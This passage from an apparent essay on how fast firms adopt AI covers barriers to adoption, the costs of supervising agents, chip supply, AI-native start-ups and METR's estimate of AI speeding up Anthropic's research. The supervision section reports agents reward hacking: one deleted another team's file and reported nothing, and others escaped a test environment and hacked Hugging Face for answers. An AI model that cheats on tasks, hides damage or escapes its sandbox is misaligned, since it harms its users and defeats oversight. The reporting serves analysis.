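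Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between these two. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He thought there was about an even chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and a 90% chance that it would within ten. He thought AI companies might then take another year or two to earn trillions, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

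Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has an interest in predicting rapid adoption. But when he spoke, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, revenue forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic have consistently been too low.

### Whether firms would hire AI as they hire people

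Patel thinks an AI worker would be easier for a firm to take on than a person. It could read all of the firm's messages and documents in minutes and learn at once what the firm's other AI workers know. Hiring people is also risky because it is hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm could test a model once and then hire as many copies as it liked. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, and that AI will be able to do whatever lets them fit in.

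The comparison with immigrants also illustrates a limit of the argument, which is that some occupations require permission as well as ability. A surgeon who moves to another country may have to requalify before she can operate, however good she is, whereas a programmer does not.

Firms also usually hire a few people at a time, for positions that already exist. An insurer with 400 claims handlers can easily find work for 20 more. If it could suddenly have 4,000, it would need more claims, or it would have to replace its current handlers and decide who supervises the new ones. That firms hire people easily therefore suggests they would take on their first AI workers quickly, but it is weaker evidence about how soon AI would do most of the work.

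A disadvantage of copies of an AI system is that they are likely to share the same weaknesses, whereas 100 new employees would each make different mistakes.

### Lack of a use, integration costs and skills

The most common barrier is that firms see no use for AI. A drop-in remote worker would remove this barrier for any work done at a computer, because a firm's owner would no longer have to find a product that fits the task. A roofer, for example, could hand over his bookkeeping and his correspondence with suppliers. He would still have to do the roofing, and Aschenbrenner accepts that robots may take longer to develop.

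More capable AI would greatly reduce integration costs. An AI that uses the same screens as the staff doesn't need special software links. Amodei said scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months, but that models still had to become more reliable at using computers. AI can also build missing links. Amodei gives the example of a firm that must rewrite an old checking program before it can use AI. The model can do the rewriting, but people still have to tell it to and change the security permissions. Small firms would gain most, since they could rent an AI worker for ten hours a month without paying for their own system.

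A firm that avoids redesign also misses the gains from it. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish three stages: AI first helps people with tasks, then takes tasks over, and finally firms rebuild their procedures around it. They expect the largest gains in the final stage. A drop-in AI worker would take over tasks but still have to go through the same forms, approvals and meetings as the person it replaced. It would be like an electric motor that replaced a factory's steam engine but left the shafts and belts in place.

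However, that motor saved only some fuel, while a drop-in worker saves wages. If office staff account for 40% of a firm's costs and AI does their work for a tenth of the price, the firm's total costs fall by 36% without any redesign. The economic effect can therefore be large even if the third premise is partly wrong.

With more capable AI, a lack of technical skills would matter much less, because staff could explain a task in ordinary language and the AI could ask questions. The firm would still need people who can decide what they want done and judge whether the AI has done it. An owner who has never managed anyone may find this difficult, so a lack of management skills would matter more.

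### Uncertain returns

Cheaper integration can remove the reason to wait. In the earlier example, integration cost 100 and the gains were equally likely to be worth 300 or 50, so waiting a year was worth 90.9 and adopting immediately was worth 75. Suppose AI does most of its own integration and the cost falls to 20. Adopting immediately is then worth 175 − 20 = 155. If the firm waits, it will adopt regardless of what it learns, because even the bad outcome is worth more than 20. Waiting is therefore worth 155 / 1.1 = 140.9.

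With these numbers, a smaller cost reduction of 30% is enough, because adopting now becomes the better choice once integration costs less than about 71.

Until the cheap AI arrives, though, the same calculation gives firms a strong reason to wait. If the firm must pay 100 today but expects to pay 20 next year, adopting now is worth 75 and waiting is worth 140.9, so the advantage of waiting rises from 15.9 to 65.9. Firms that expect the drop-in worker should therefore put off expensive reorganisation, and this delay would make the jump in Aschenbrenner's sonic boom larger.

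Low integration costs help less when the bad outcome is a disaster. Suppose the bad outcome is a loss of 100 instead of a gain of 50. Adopting now at a cost of 20 is then worth (300 − 100) / 2 − 20 = 80. If the firm waits, it can avoid the disaster, and its expected profit is worth 280 / 2 / 1.1 = 127.3 today. The firm would have good reason to wait even if integration were free. More capable AI therefore removes uncertainty about returns as a barrier when the worst case is a disappointing tool, but not when it is a lawsuit or a large theft.

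### Reliability, liability and licences

Reliability is partly a capability, so better AI is more reliable. Patel says AI does about a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing the best clips from his interviews, and that he can't help it improve as he could help an employee. An AI that learned from his corrections would solve this problem. Firms whose tasks are easy to check could confirm the improvement within days. Firms where errors are rare and very damaging would also need proof that the AI is reliable, which takes time to collect even if the AI is already good enough.

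More capable AI lowers the liability barrier much less. In the earlier example, the bank could profit from a payment agent only if the chance of a $50 million judgment was below 3% a year. If a better agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, yearly refunds fall from $500,000 to $50,000 and that limit rises to 3.9%, but the bank still doesn't know whether the true chance is 1% or 10%.

Fewer mistakes should also make a court judgment against the firm less likely, and a long record of few mistakes would help an insurer price the risk. Greater capability therefore weakens this barrier indirectly and with a delay. Rothschild and colleagues expect most firms to keep agents in assistive or advisory roles until monitoring, incident response and liability rules are routine.

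Licensing rules stay in force however capable the AI is. AI could prepare a stronger application and answer the regulator's questions faster, but a parliament or an agency still has to give permission. Amodei himself gives the example of medicine, saying that it took a year and a half to get COVID-19 vaccines to everyone despite the pandemic's urgency, and that polio persists in remote places although a vaccine has existed for more than 50 years. He calls polio the most difficult case and expects most economic diffusion to be easier.

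A drop-in AI worker would therefore do the most to reduce the barriers that stop the most firms today, which are a lack of uses for AI and a lack of skills. Many of these firms would then face questions of liability and permission for the first time.

### Resistance from staff

More capable AI could increase staff resistance. A claims handler may welcome a tool that summarises files, but has less reason to welcome one that settles claims on its own. The AI would also have to learn things nobody has written down, such as which garages inflate their estimates, and the staff who know these things would be training their own replacement.

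A firm can avoid dismissals by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of a department leaves each year, half the original staff will be gone after a little over four years. Waiting for people to leave reduces the conflict, but it takes several years even when the AI can do the whole job from the first day. A firm in serious financial trouble would probably not wait that long.

### Software engineering as a test case

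If capability removes barriers, the effect should appear first in software engineering. Programmers already work at computers, usually need no licence, and many like new tools. They can run automatic tests on an AI's work and undo a bad change. Patel adds that the codebase, all of a program's code, is a ready-made memory. A new engineer might need six months to understand it. Amodei replies that a model can gain the same understanding by reading it, and that his engineers rarely complain that the AI lacks experience at the company.

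Use has grown accordingly, and engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Amodei says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is extremely easy to set up, and that he sees no good reason why developers at large companies should start using it later than those at start-ups. But start-ups still adopt such products many months earlier. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, executives have to understand why they should spend perhaps $50 million on it, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

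This is evidence against the fourth premise in its strongest form, because a product that needs almost no integration was still delayed. But the delays lasted only months, and some companies shortened them. Amodei says many enterprises found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process and moved much faster than when Anthropic sold them plain access to its models. Firms can evidently change their own rules to get a more valuable product, but they still have to follow their regulators' rules.

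Coding models have raised productivity by less than the share of code they write would suggest. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, and by February 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers. He calls this a very weak criterion, because engineers also set up computers, test features and write design documents. He estimated that coding models sped up work overall by only 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

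Amodei uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why the remaining steps matter. If AI cuts the time for a share *s* of the work to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the work goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. A speed-up of 15% to 20% corresponds to an *s* of 13% to 17%. So if writing code took only about a sixth of the time, the work would speed up by no more than about 20% even if AI wrote nearly all the code instantly. Some of the time saved may also have gone into checking the AI's code.

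Patel was sceptical of even this gain. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done, and he saw no wave of new software in the wider world. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about productivity. His figure is a rough personal estimate, though, and the study tested models that are now well out of date. His estimate more than tripled in six months and he expected it to keep rising, so the speed-up is probably larger by now.

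Software firms have also changed how they work. Rothschild and colleagues count coding among the first fields to show elements of the rebuilding stage. Agents increasingly plan and write programs, while people decide what to build and edit the result. So the claim that firms need no redesign does not fit the field where AI has advanced furthest. But this redesign began within a few years of the first capable coding tools, which suggests that the transition can be fast even if it takes effort.

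Other office work has some of the same advantages. An accountant's records are mostly digital, and many of the figures have to add up. But much of what a good employee knows is not in any file. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable AI could learn this from past edits, online comments and conversations with the staff.

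The lack of automatic tests outside software may be a bigger problem. Tests can quickly expose a faulty program, but a bad legal strategy may look good for two years. Amodei is less certain about tasks whose results are hard to verify, although he says models already apply much of what they learn from verifiable tasks to these. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in software, where an engineer can restore yesterday's version of a program. A bank, for example, may not recover a payment to a fraudster. The delay of several months at large software users is therefore probably close to the minimum for other office work.

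### What it costs to supervise agents

An AI that works alone for days saves more labour than one that waits for instructions, but it can also do more damage before anyone checks its work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a behaviour called reward hacking. For example, an agent may tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

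*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A manager who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had succeeded.

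Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. To see what these rates could mean for a firm, suppose that each task an agent completes honestly saves $100. If the agent cheats and nobody notices, the firm saves nothing and pays $1,000 to fix the problem. A person can check a task in 20 minutes for $20 and always catches cheating. When the check catches a cheat, the firm loses only the $100 saving.

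| Model | Runs with cheating | Average gain per task, unchecked | Average gain per task, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $91 | $79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $55 | $76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $12 | $72 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | −$105 | $61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | −$460 | $29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | −$591 | $17 |

Checking every task saves the firm money if the agent cheats on more than 2% of them. Only a few models are below that limit. If an unnoticed cheat costs $10,000, the limit falls to 0.2%, and the firm should check every task even with the best model in the table. The rates are averages over Gray Swan's scenarios, so a firm with different tasks could see much more or much less cheating.

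Checking also limits how much labour the firm can save. If a person needs two hours to do a task and 20 minutes to check it, each person can get at most six times as much done with agents, even if the agents work instantly. The firm could check only a sample, but then it would miss some cheating. It could have another AI do the checking, but it would have to trust that AI.

Better models don't reliably solve the problem of cheating. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's methods matter. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that openly available models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, so firms that choose them to save money may spend more on supervision. More capable agents can also cheat in ways that less capable ones could not.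 The same article reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Gray Swan's test has no human comparison, so it does not show that agents are less trustworthy than employees, some of whom also cheat. But firms have long experience of how people misbehave and which controls work. They can build up similar experience with agents, though each new model may behave differently from the last. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough that trust in one model is a poor reason to trust another.

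### Whether there are enough chips

A firm that wants 4,000 AI workers has to buy or rent the computer chips to run them. Aschenbrenner expected developers to have enough chips to run many millions of copies when AI matched human workers, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people. More recent estimates suggest chips could be scarce for some years.

Patel estimates that AI developers' computing power triples every year, while Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year. He gets the tripling by multiplying three annual growth factors: better chips (1.4), new chip factories (1.2) and factory capacity moved from phones and other devices to AI (1.8). He expects there to be less capacity left to move from around the end of 2027, when AI would use 86% of the output of one leading production process, up from 60%.

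Suppose there were enough chips to run one million AI workers when the drop-in worker arrived. If supply kept tripling every year, there would be enough for 100 million after a little over four years. If it grew only from the first two sources, by a factor of 1.68 a year, that would take almost nine years. Even with this slower growth, it would take less than four years if developers also found ways to run twice as many workers on each chip every year. A shortage of chips could delay wide use by several years, but efficiency gains could remove much of the delay.

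Scarce chips would also become expensive. Patel calculates that if an H100, a widely used AI chip, could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times its current market price. That is about $29 for each hour of the year. A clerk who earns $48,000 a year costs about $23 an hour, so a firm would not replace her with an AI that needed a whole chip and worked at her speed. Firms would then use AI workers first in the best-paid jobs, and Patel expects many popular uses of AI would become too expensive.

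The price might not rise that much. Millions of AI engineers could make each engineer less valuable, although Patel doubts this because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run. One reader of his post suggested that the rent could fall to $50,000 once agents had taken over coding. Patel also notes that predictions of raw material shortages have often been wrong. A clerk's job may also not need the largest model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a shortage as likely, especially for agents that work through long documents and histories, and predicts that everyday users will move to smaller models, which will quickly match today's best models.

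AI developers could also outbid other users of chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming into service that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Uncertainty about how quickly firms will adopt AI limits how many chips developers order. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Amodei has to decide how much computing power to buy before he knows how quickly customers will want it. He said that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if he bought enough computing power for that and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He therefore plans for slower growth and accepts that he may have to turn customers away. If firms did rush to hire AI workers, there might not be enough computing power to run them.

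## Whether new firms can bypass slow ones

An insurer that takes ten years to reorganise its claims department can delay AI's impact only if it keeps its customers for that long. A new insurer could use software to settle most claims from the start and hire people only for disputed ones. If it charged less and customers moved to it, the old insurer's barriers to adoption would no longer delay AI's impact.

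Tyler Cowen thinks that adding AI to existing routines brings only marginal gains, according to Spoken Goods' podcast summary, *Tyler Cowen on why AI hasn't changed the world yet*. He thinks large gains require new organisations built around AI, which he expects to take 20 years or more. His historical example is General Motors, which struggled to adopt Toyota's better methods.

New firms can speed up AI's impact only if starting afresh gives them a large cost advantage, customers are willing to switch, and the firms can get the capital and permits they need to grow.

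### How quickly business moves between firms

Jobs constantly move between workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reports that growing and newly opened US workplaces added 7.4 million jobs in the first quarter of 2026, or 5.5% of private employment, while shrinking and closing workplaces cut 7.3 million. Gains and losses together equaled 11% of private employment, down from 15% to 16% a quarter in the early 1990s, according to the bureau.

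New firms account for little of this movement. Workplaces that appeared for the first time had 949,000 jobs, about 0.7% of private employment, and some of these workplaces were branches of existing companies.

The share of workers at young firms is a better guide to how fast new firms replace old ones. US firms at least ten years old employ around 80% of workers, according to *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025). If that share holds and every firm founded from now on is built around AI, these new firms will employ about a fifth of workers in ten years. Even if each of their workers produced a third more than workers elsewhere, they would account for only 25% of output.

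AI firms might grow much faster than earlier new firms. If new firms start with 1% of a market that stays the same size and their sales grow by 20% a year, they need about 21 years to win half of it. Amazon's *AWS global startup trends report reveals AI-native startups are reaching billion-dollar valuations* gives average revenue growth of 65% a year for start-ups in general and 156% for those with AI at the core of their products. Winning half the market would take about eight years at the first rate and just over four at the second. But Amazon sells computing power to start-ups, so it has an interest in reporting fast growth, and few companies keep growing by 156% a year once they are large.

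### What a new firm gains by starting afresh

New firms are not always better at using new technology. Crouzet and colleagues had a language model classify 10,876 twentieth-century inventions by whether a young or an old firm commercialised them most successfully. Old firms' share of these successes roughly matched their share of employment. DuPont, for example, was over a century old when it brought nylon to market, while new firms led in cars, aircraft and semiconductors.

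Crouzet and colleagues argue that old firms struggle when a technology requires a different style of work. Carmakers easily fitted better hardware into their existing systems, but software was harder because it depends more on flexibility and creativity than on preventing errors. In their model, managers who want to do something new must first argue against rules the firm made to solve past problems, and older firms have more of these rules.

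One study used patents to predict how the mix of occupations in each industry would change, and how much that would change the industry's style of work. Young firms grew faster relative to old ones where the predicted change in style of work was larger. The number of new patents made no difference.

By this reasoning, a new insurer has little advantage if AI only helps staff write emails, because an old insurer can buy the same chatbot. The new insurer has a larger advantage if software pays claims, because the old one would have to rewrite its approval rules and change many jobs. Most firms still use AI for a small part of their work, so the full advantage of starting afresh may not have appeared yet.

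Yotzov and colleagues found in their survey of executives that younger firms use AI more. Start-ups have historically adopted new technology later than established firms because they had less capital and smaller scale, according to *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026). But they can now pay for AI as they use it.

Some established firms also change quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the payments company Block laid off about half its staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools had made a new way of working possible. Critics suspected that Block was correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic, which its finance chief denied. If the threat of new competitors pushes established firms to make such changes, new firms can speed up AI's impact even without winning much of the market. However, a company can lay people off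 much faster than it can reorganize the work they did.

### How large the cost advantage is

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared US start-ups of the same age and industry and found that those built around AI had 25% fewer employees but similar valuations. That figure comes from companies backed by the start-up programme Y Combinator, according to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* In a broader sample the gap was 12%. It was much larger in services such as health care and media, where AI firms had about 30% as many employees as their peers.

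Start-ups had smaller teams when AI was part of the product they sold. Staff use of AI tools did not predict a smaller team after adjustment for other differences. These are correlations among start-ups, so they don't show how much cheaper a new insurer would be than an old one. Valuations reflect what investors hope for as well as what a company earns.

The data on revenue per employee conflict. Amazon reports that 55% of start-ups with AI at their core earn more than $400,000 per employee. But *Beyond Benchmarks 2026* (2026), a report by the investment firm Emergence Capital, found that companies without AI still earn more per employee in every segment it covers.

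Revenue per employee is a poor measure of a cost advantage because it leaves out what the firm pays for AI. Suppose an AI firm has ten employees and revenue of $5 million, while a conventional rival needs 15 employees for the same revenue. Revenue per employee is $500,000 at the AI firm and $333,000 at its rival. But if the AI firm pays $2 million to a model developer, it has only $300,000 per employee left for wages and everything else.

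Gupta and colleagues have better evidence of cause and effect. They followed 94,789 US start-ups founded before ChatGPT and compared those whose staff did many tasks AI can help with to those whose staff did few. They estimate that a start-up where AI could help with every task cut employment by 8% after ChatGPT's release. The average start-up scored 31% on this measure of exposure, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. More exposed start-ups also became more likely to rank in the top quarter for sales per employee.

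AI therefore seems to have made these start-ups more efficient, but not nearly enough to drive established firms out of business. The advantage could be larger for firms that design their work around AI from the start, and better models should increase it.

### Whether more new firms are appearing

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that after generative AI arrived, the number of new US firms rose by over 20% more in industries highly exposed to AI than in others. Gupta and colleagues found a smaller effect, of 6%, among high-growth start-ups. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that areas of China with more AI expertise had a surge of new small firms but fewer new large ones.

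Most new businesses are tiny, though. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) counts 534,947 applications to start a US business in September 2026, and projects that about 29,000 of them, or 5%, will lead to a business with employees within a year. Gallacher's *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (2026) found that total applications had surged since 2024, while those from founders who planned to pay wages had fallen. He suggests that AI may be helping people start businesses alone.

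Businesses started by one person are rarely a threat to a large company. *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examines more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where developers present new products. The number of solo founders rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but teams still dominated the top of the rankings.

It is too early to know how many of the new firms will survive, since a company founded in 2024 is less than three years old.

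Many AI start-ups also sell to old firms rather than trying to replace them. Bena and colleagues classified start-ups as AI-native if their product depends on generative AI, which was true of 42.8% of those founded since 2023 that had enough information online. Among AI-native start-ups of all ages, 57% build products for a particular industry or workflow. A start-up that sells better claims software to insurers still has to wait for them to buy it and reorganise around it. To avoid that wait, it would have to sell insurance itself.

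### Barriers that new firms also face

Starting a software company now takes less money. Gupta and colleagues found that investors who had focused on markets exposed to AI made 7% more investments after ChatGPT's release, while their average initial investment shrank by 12%. But a new insurer still needs reserves to pay claims, even if it has no employees, and a new factory still needs machines.

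New firms need the same licences as old ones but have no track record to show regulators or customers. A hospital or a government department may require a supplier to show several years of accounts and past contracts before it can bid, and a new firm cannot meet that requirement sooner by using a better model.

Unclear liability may hold new firms back less than established ones. If a court orders a firm to pay $50 million for an AI agent's mistakes, a large bank loses the full amount, while a start-up with $5 million in assets goes bankrupt and its owners lose at most what they have invested. The start-up therefore has more reason to take the risk. But its customers may not trust it, because they might never get their money back, so they may insist that it buy insurance.

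Nearly all AI-native start-ups also depend on a few suppliers. Bena and colleagues estimate that only about 5% have little need for other companies' models. Those suppliers could raise their prices or start selling competing products. *Coopting Disruption* (2024) argues that the large technology companies have stayed dominant for twenty years partly by funding start-ups that might threaten them and controlling those start-ups' access to resources. A large company could slow AI's impact by holding back a start-up's product that competes with its own, but it can also sell a start-up's invention to more customers.

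### Software services and hospital care

A new software company needs no licence for most products, and it can rent computing power and AI models. It can sell to customers anywhere, and they can try the product for a month and then cancel. HRD gives the example of FazeShift, where ten people use AI to handle invoices and collect payments for other companies. A conventional supplier would need far more staff to do the same work. Customers can also become competitors, since some now build software with AI instead of buying it.

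However, established software companies are already among the fastest adopters of AI. New firms can enter the software market easily, but there are few slow competitors for them to bypass.

New firms can't easily bypass slow hospitals. A new hospital needs a building, equipment, a state licence and licensed doctors and nurses. Many US states also require a certificate of need, so the company must show that the area needs another hospital before building one. Existing hospitals can often object. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions, which generally include having nurses on duty around the clock.

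Even if a new hospital gets every permit, it might not be cheaper than an existing one. Suppose an existing hospital costs $300 million a year to run, and a fifth of that pays for office work. A new hospital that used AI to do this work at a tenth of the cost would save $54 million a year. But if it costs $600 million to build and investors want a 10% return, it must earn an extra $60 million a year to pay them. The old hospital has already paid for its building, so it can charge less despite its inefficient office. Factory owners with working steam engines were in a similar position when electric motors arrived.

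New firms can still take over parts of a hospital's work that don't need the building, such as billing or online consultations. Gallacher's figures for business applications suggest that health care as a whole is fairly open to small firms.

| Sector | AI exposure score | Change in business applications, October 2022 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +6.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.71 | +45.8% |
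| Information, including software publishing | 1.11 | +38.3% |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.59 | +31.8% |
| Construction | −1.10 | +7.1% |

The health care figure covers therapists and home-care agencies as well as hospitals, so it is not evidence that anyone is building hospitals around AI.

Finance has the highest exposure to AI of any sector in the data, but applications to start new businesses there have hardly grown. Licences and capital requirements may be the reason, although Gallacher cannot rule out other trends within sectors. The rules that make large banks cautious about AI also protect them from new competitors, so if regulation is the reason, new firms will do least to speed up AI's impact in the sectors where they are most needed.

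### Firms run largely by AI

Having AI do nearly all the work, including management, could remove one limit on how fast new firms grow. A start-up that doubles its sales every year usually has to hire and train many people, and its founders gradually lose track of what everyone is doing. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that because AI workers can be copied and merged, firms staffed by them would grow and improve at unprecedented speed, and competition would select the best of these firms just as fast.

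If an AI-run claims department works well in Ohio, the insurer that owns it could copy the whole department for Texas, including everything it has learned. An ordinary insurer can copy its manuals but not its experienced staff. Copying whole departments would spread successful methods much faster than they spread now, but the insurer expanding into Texas would still need a licence there, enough chips, and customers who trust it.

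In *Why CEOs need to prepare for AI-only rivals* (2025), the consultancy BCG describes significant technical hurdles but expects developers to overcome them. One hurdle is that many business processes are long chains of decisions. A sales agent, for example, has to find potential customers, decide whom to contact first and when, and know when to give up.

*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, puts the first corporations without human workers in 2032 and describes most of them as gimmicks. In this scenario, automated management then spreads quickly, but many firms keep people for physical work until cheap robots arrive in the late 2030s. The dates are guesses, but even here firms without human workers take years to become important.

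Company law already limits how far a firm can replace people with AI. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Britain requires at least one human director. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports.

None of these rules sets a minimum number of employees, so a small company could legally have one director and leave all its daily work to AI. The director would still have a legal duty to oversee the company. If the AI made thousands of decisions a day and she read none of them, she could find it hard to convince a court that she had met that duty.

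## Whether AI progress itself depends on wide adoption

AI models might improve just as fast even if every insurer put off using AI for ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast and the *AI 2027* scenario both assume something like this. In both, AI companies use their own models to build better ones, so whether other firms buy them hardly affects progress. Slow adoption would then delay AI's economic impact but not its most consequential capabilities, such as doing research without people.

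AI progress can continue without wide adoption only if AI speeds up research inside AI companies and those companies can still get enough money, chips and training data. There is now fairly good evidence of the speed-up, but it is less clear that AI companies could keep going without customers.

### AI companies as their own first customers

An AI company avoids most of the barriers that slow AI adoption at an insurer. Much of its work is software engineering, where there are few such barriers, and it can use a new model before releasing it. Its failed experiments also rarely expose it to customer lawsuits.

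Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own use of AI has deepened. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. They then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final step, "closing the loop", a model would design and train its successor by itself. Anthropic says it has not reached this step and that reaching it is not inevitable.

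Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but their research output may not have grown as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. His assumption is also doubtful, since a model may write 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50.

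### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

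The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Overall, METR also judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

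The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is probably not real, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The apparent pace of AI progress also depends on whether one counts unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He says that someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view.

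Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thinks other causes were probably more important in late 2025.

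Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgements, although some published data supports the roughly twofold speed-up. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

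#### How much faster researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if overall progress becomes twice as fast, researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

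Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, so research speed is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, researchers would need nine times as much labour to find methods three times as fast. Allowing for other assumptions, she gets a range of four to nine times as much. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work.

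Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's figure. But in February 2026 Amodei put the overall gain from coding models at only 15% to 20%. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but a rise from one to the other within nine months would be remarkable. Developers in an earlier study thought AI made them faster when it made them slower, so the staff's reports are weak evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on METR's twofold estimate. If the estimate is 1.4 instead, her method gives a much smaller figure.

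#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such progress.

The company moved towards this conclusion over about three months. In August it published a document saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold,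 but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the statement is partly a forecast. A company about to sell shares has an incentive to describe its progress as fast, but crossing this threshold also brings extra safety rules, which gives it a reason to be careful.

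None of this acceleration required insurers or hospitals to reorganise, which strongly supports the view that AI companies can speed up their research while most firms barely use AI. However, revenue from customers helped pay for the chips.

### The revenue that pays for chips

In Cotra's simple model, a company with nine times the labour and unchanged compute for experiments would do research three times as fast as before. If it lost half that compute, its research would be only about 2.1 times as fast. It would also have less compute for training the finished model.

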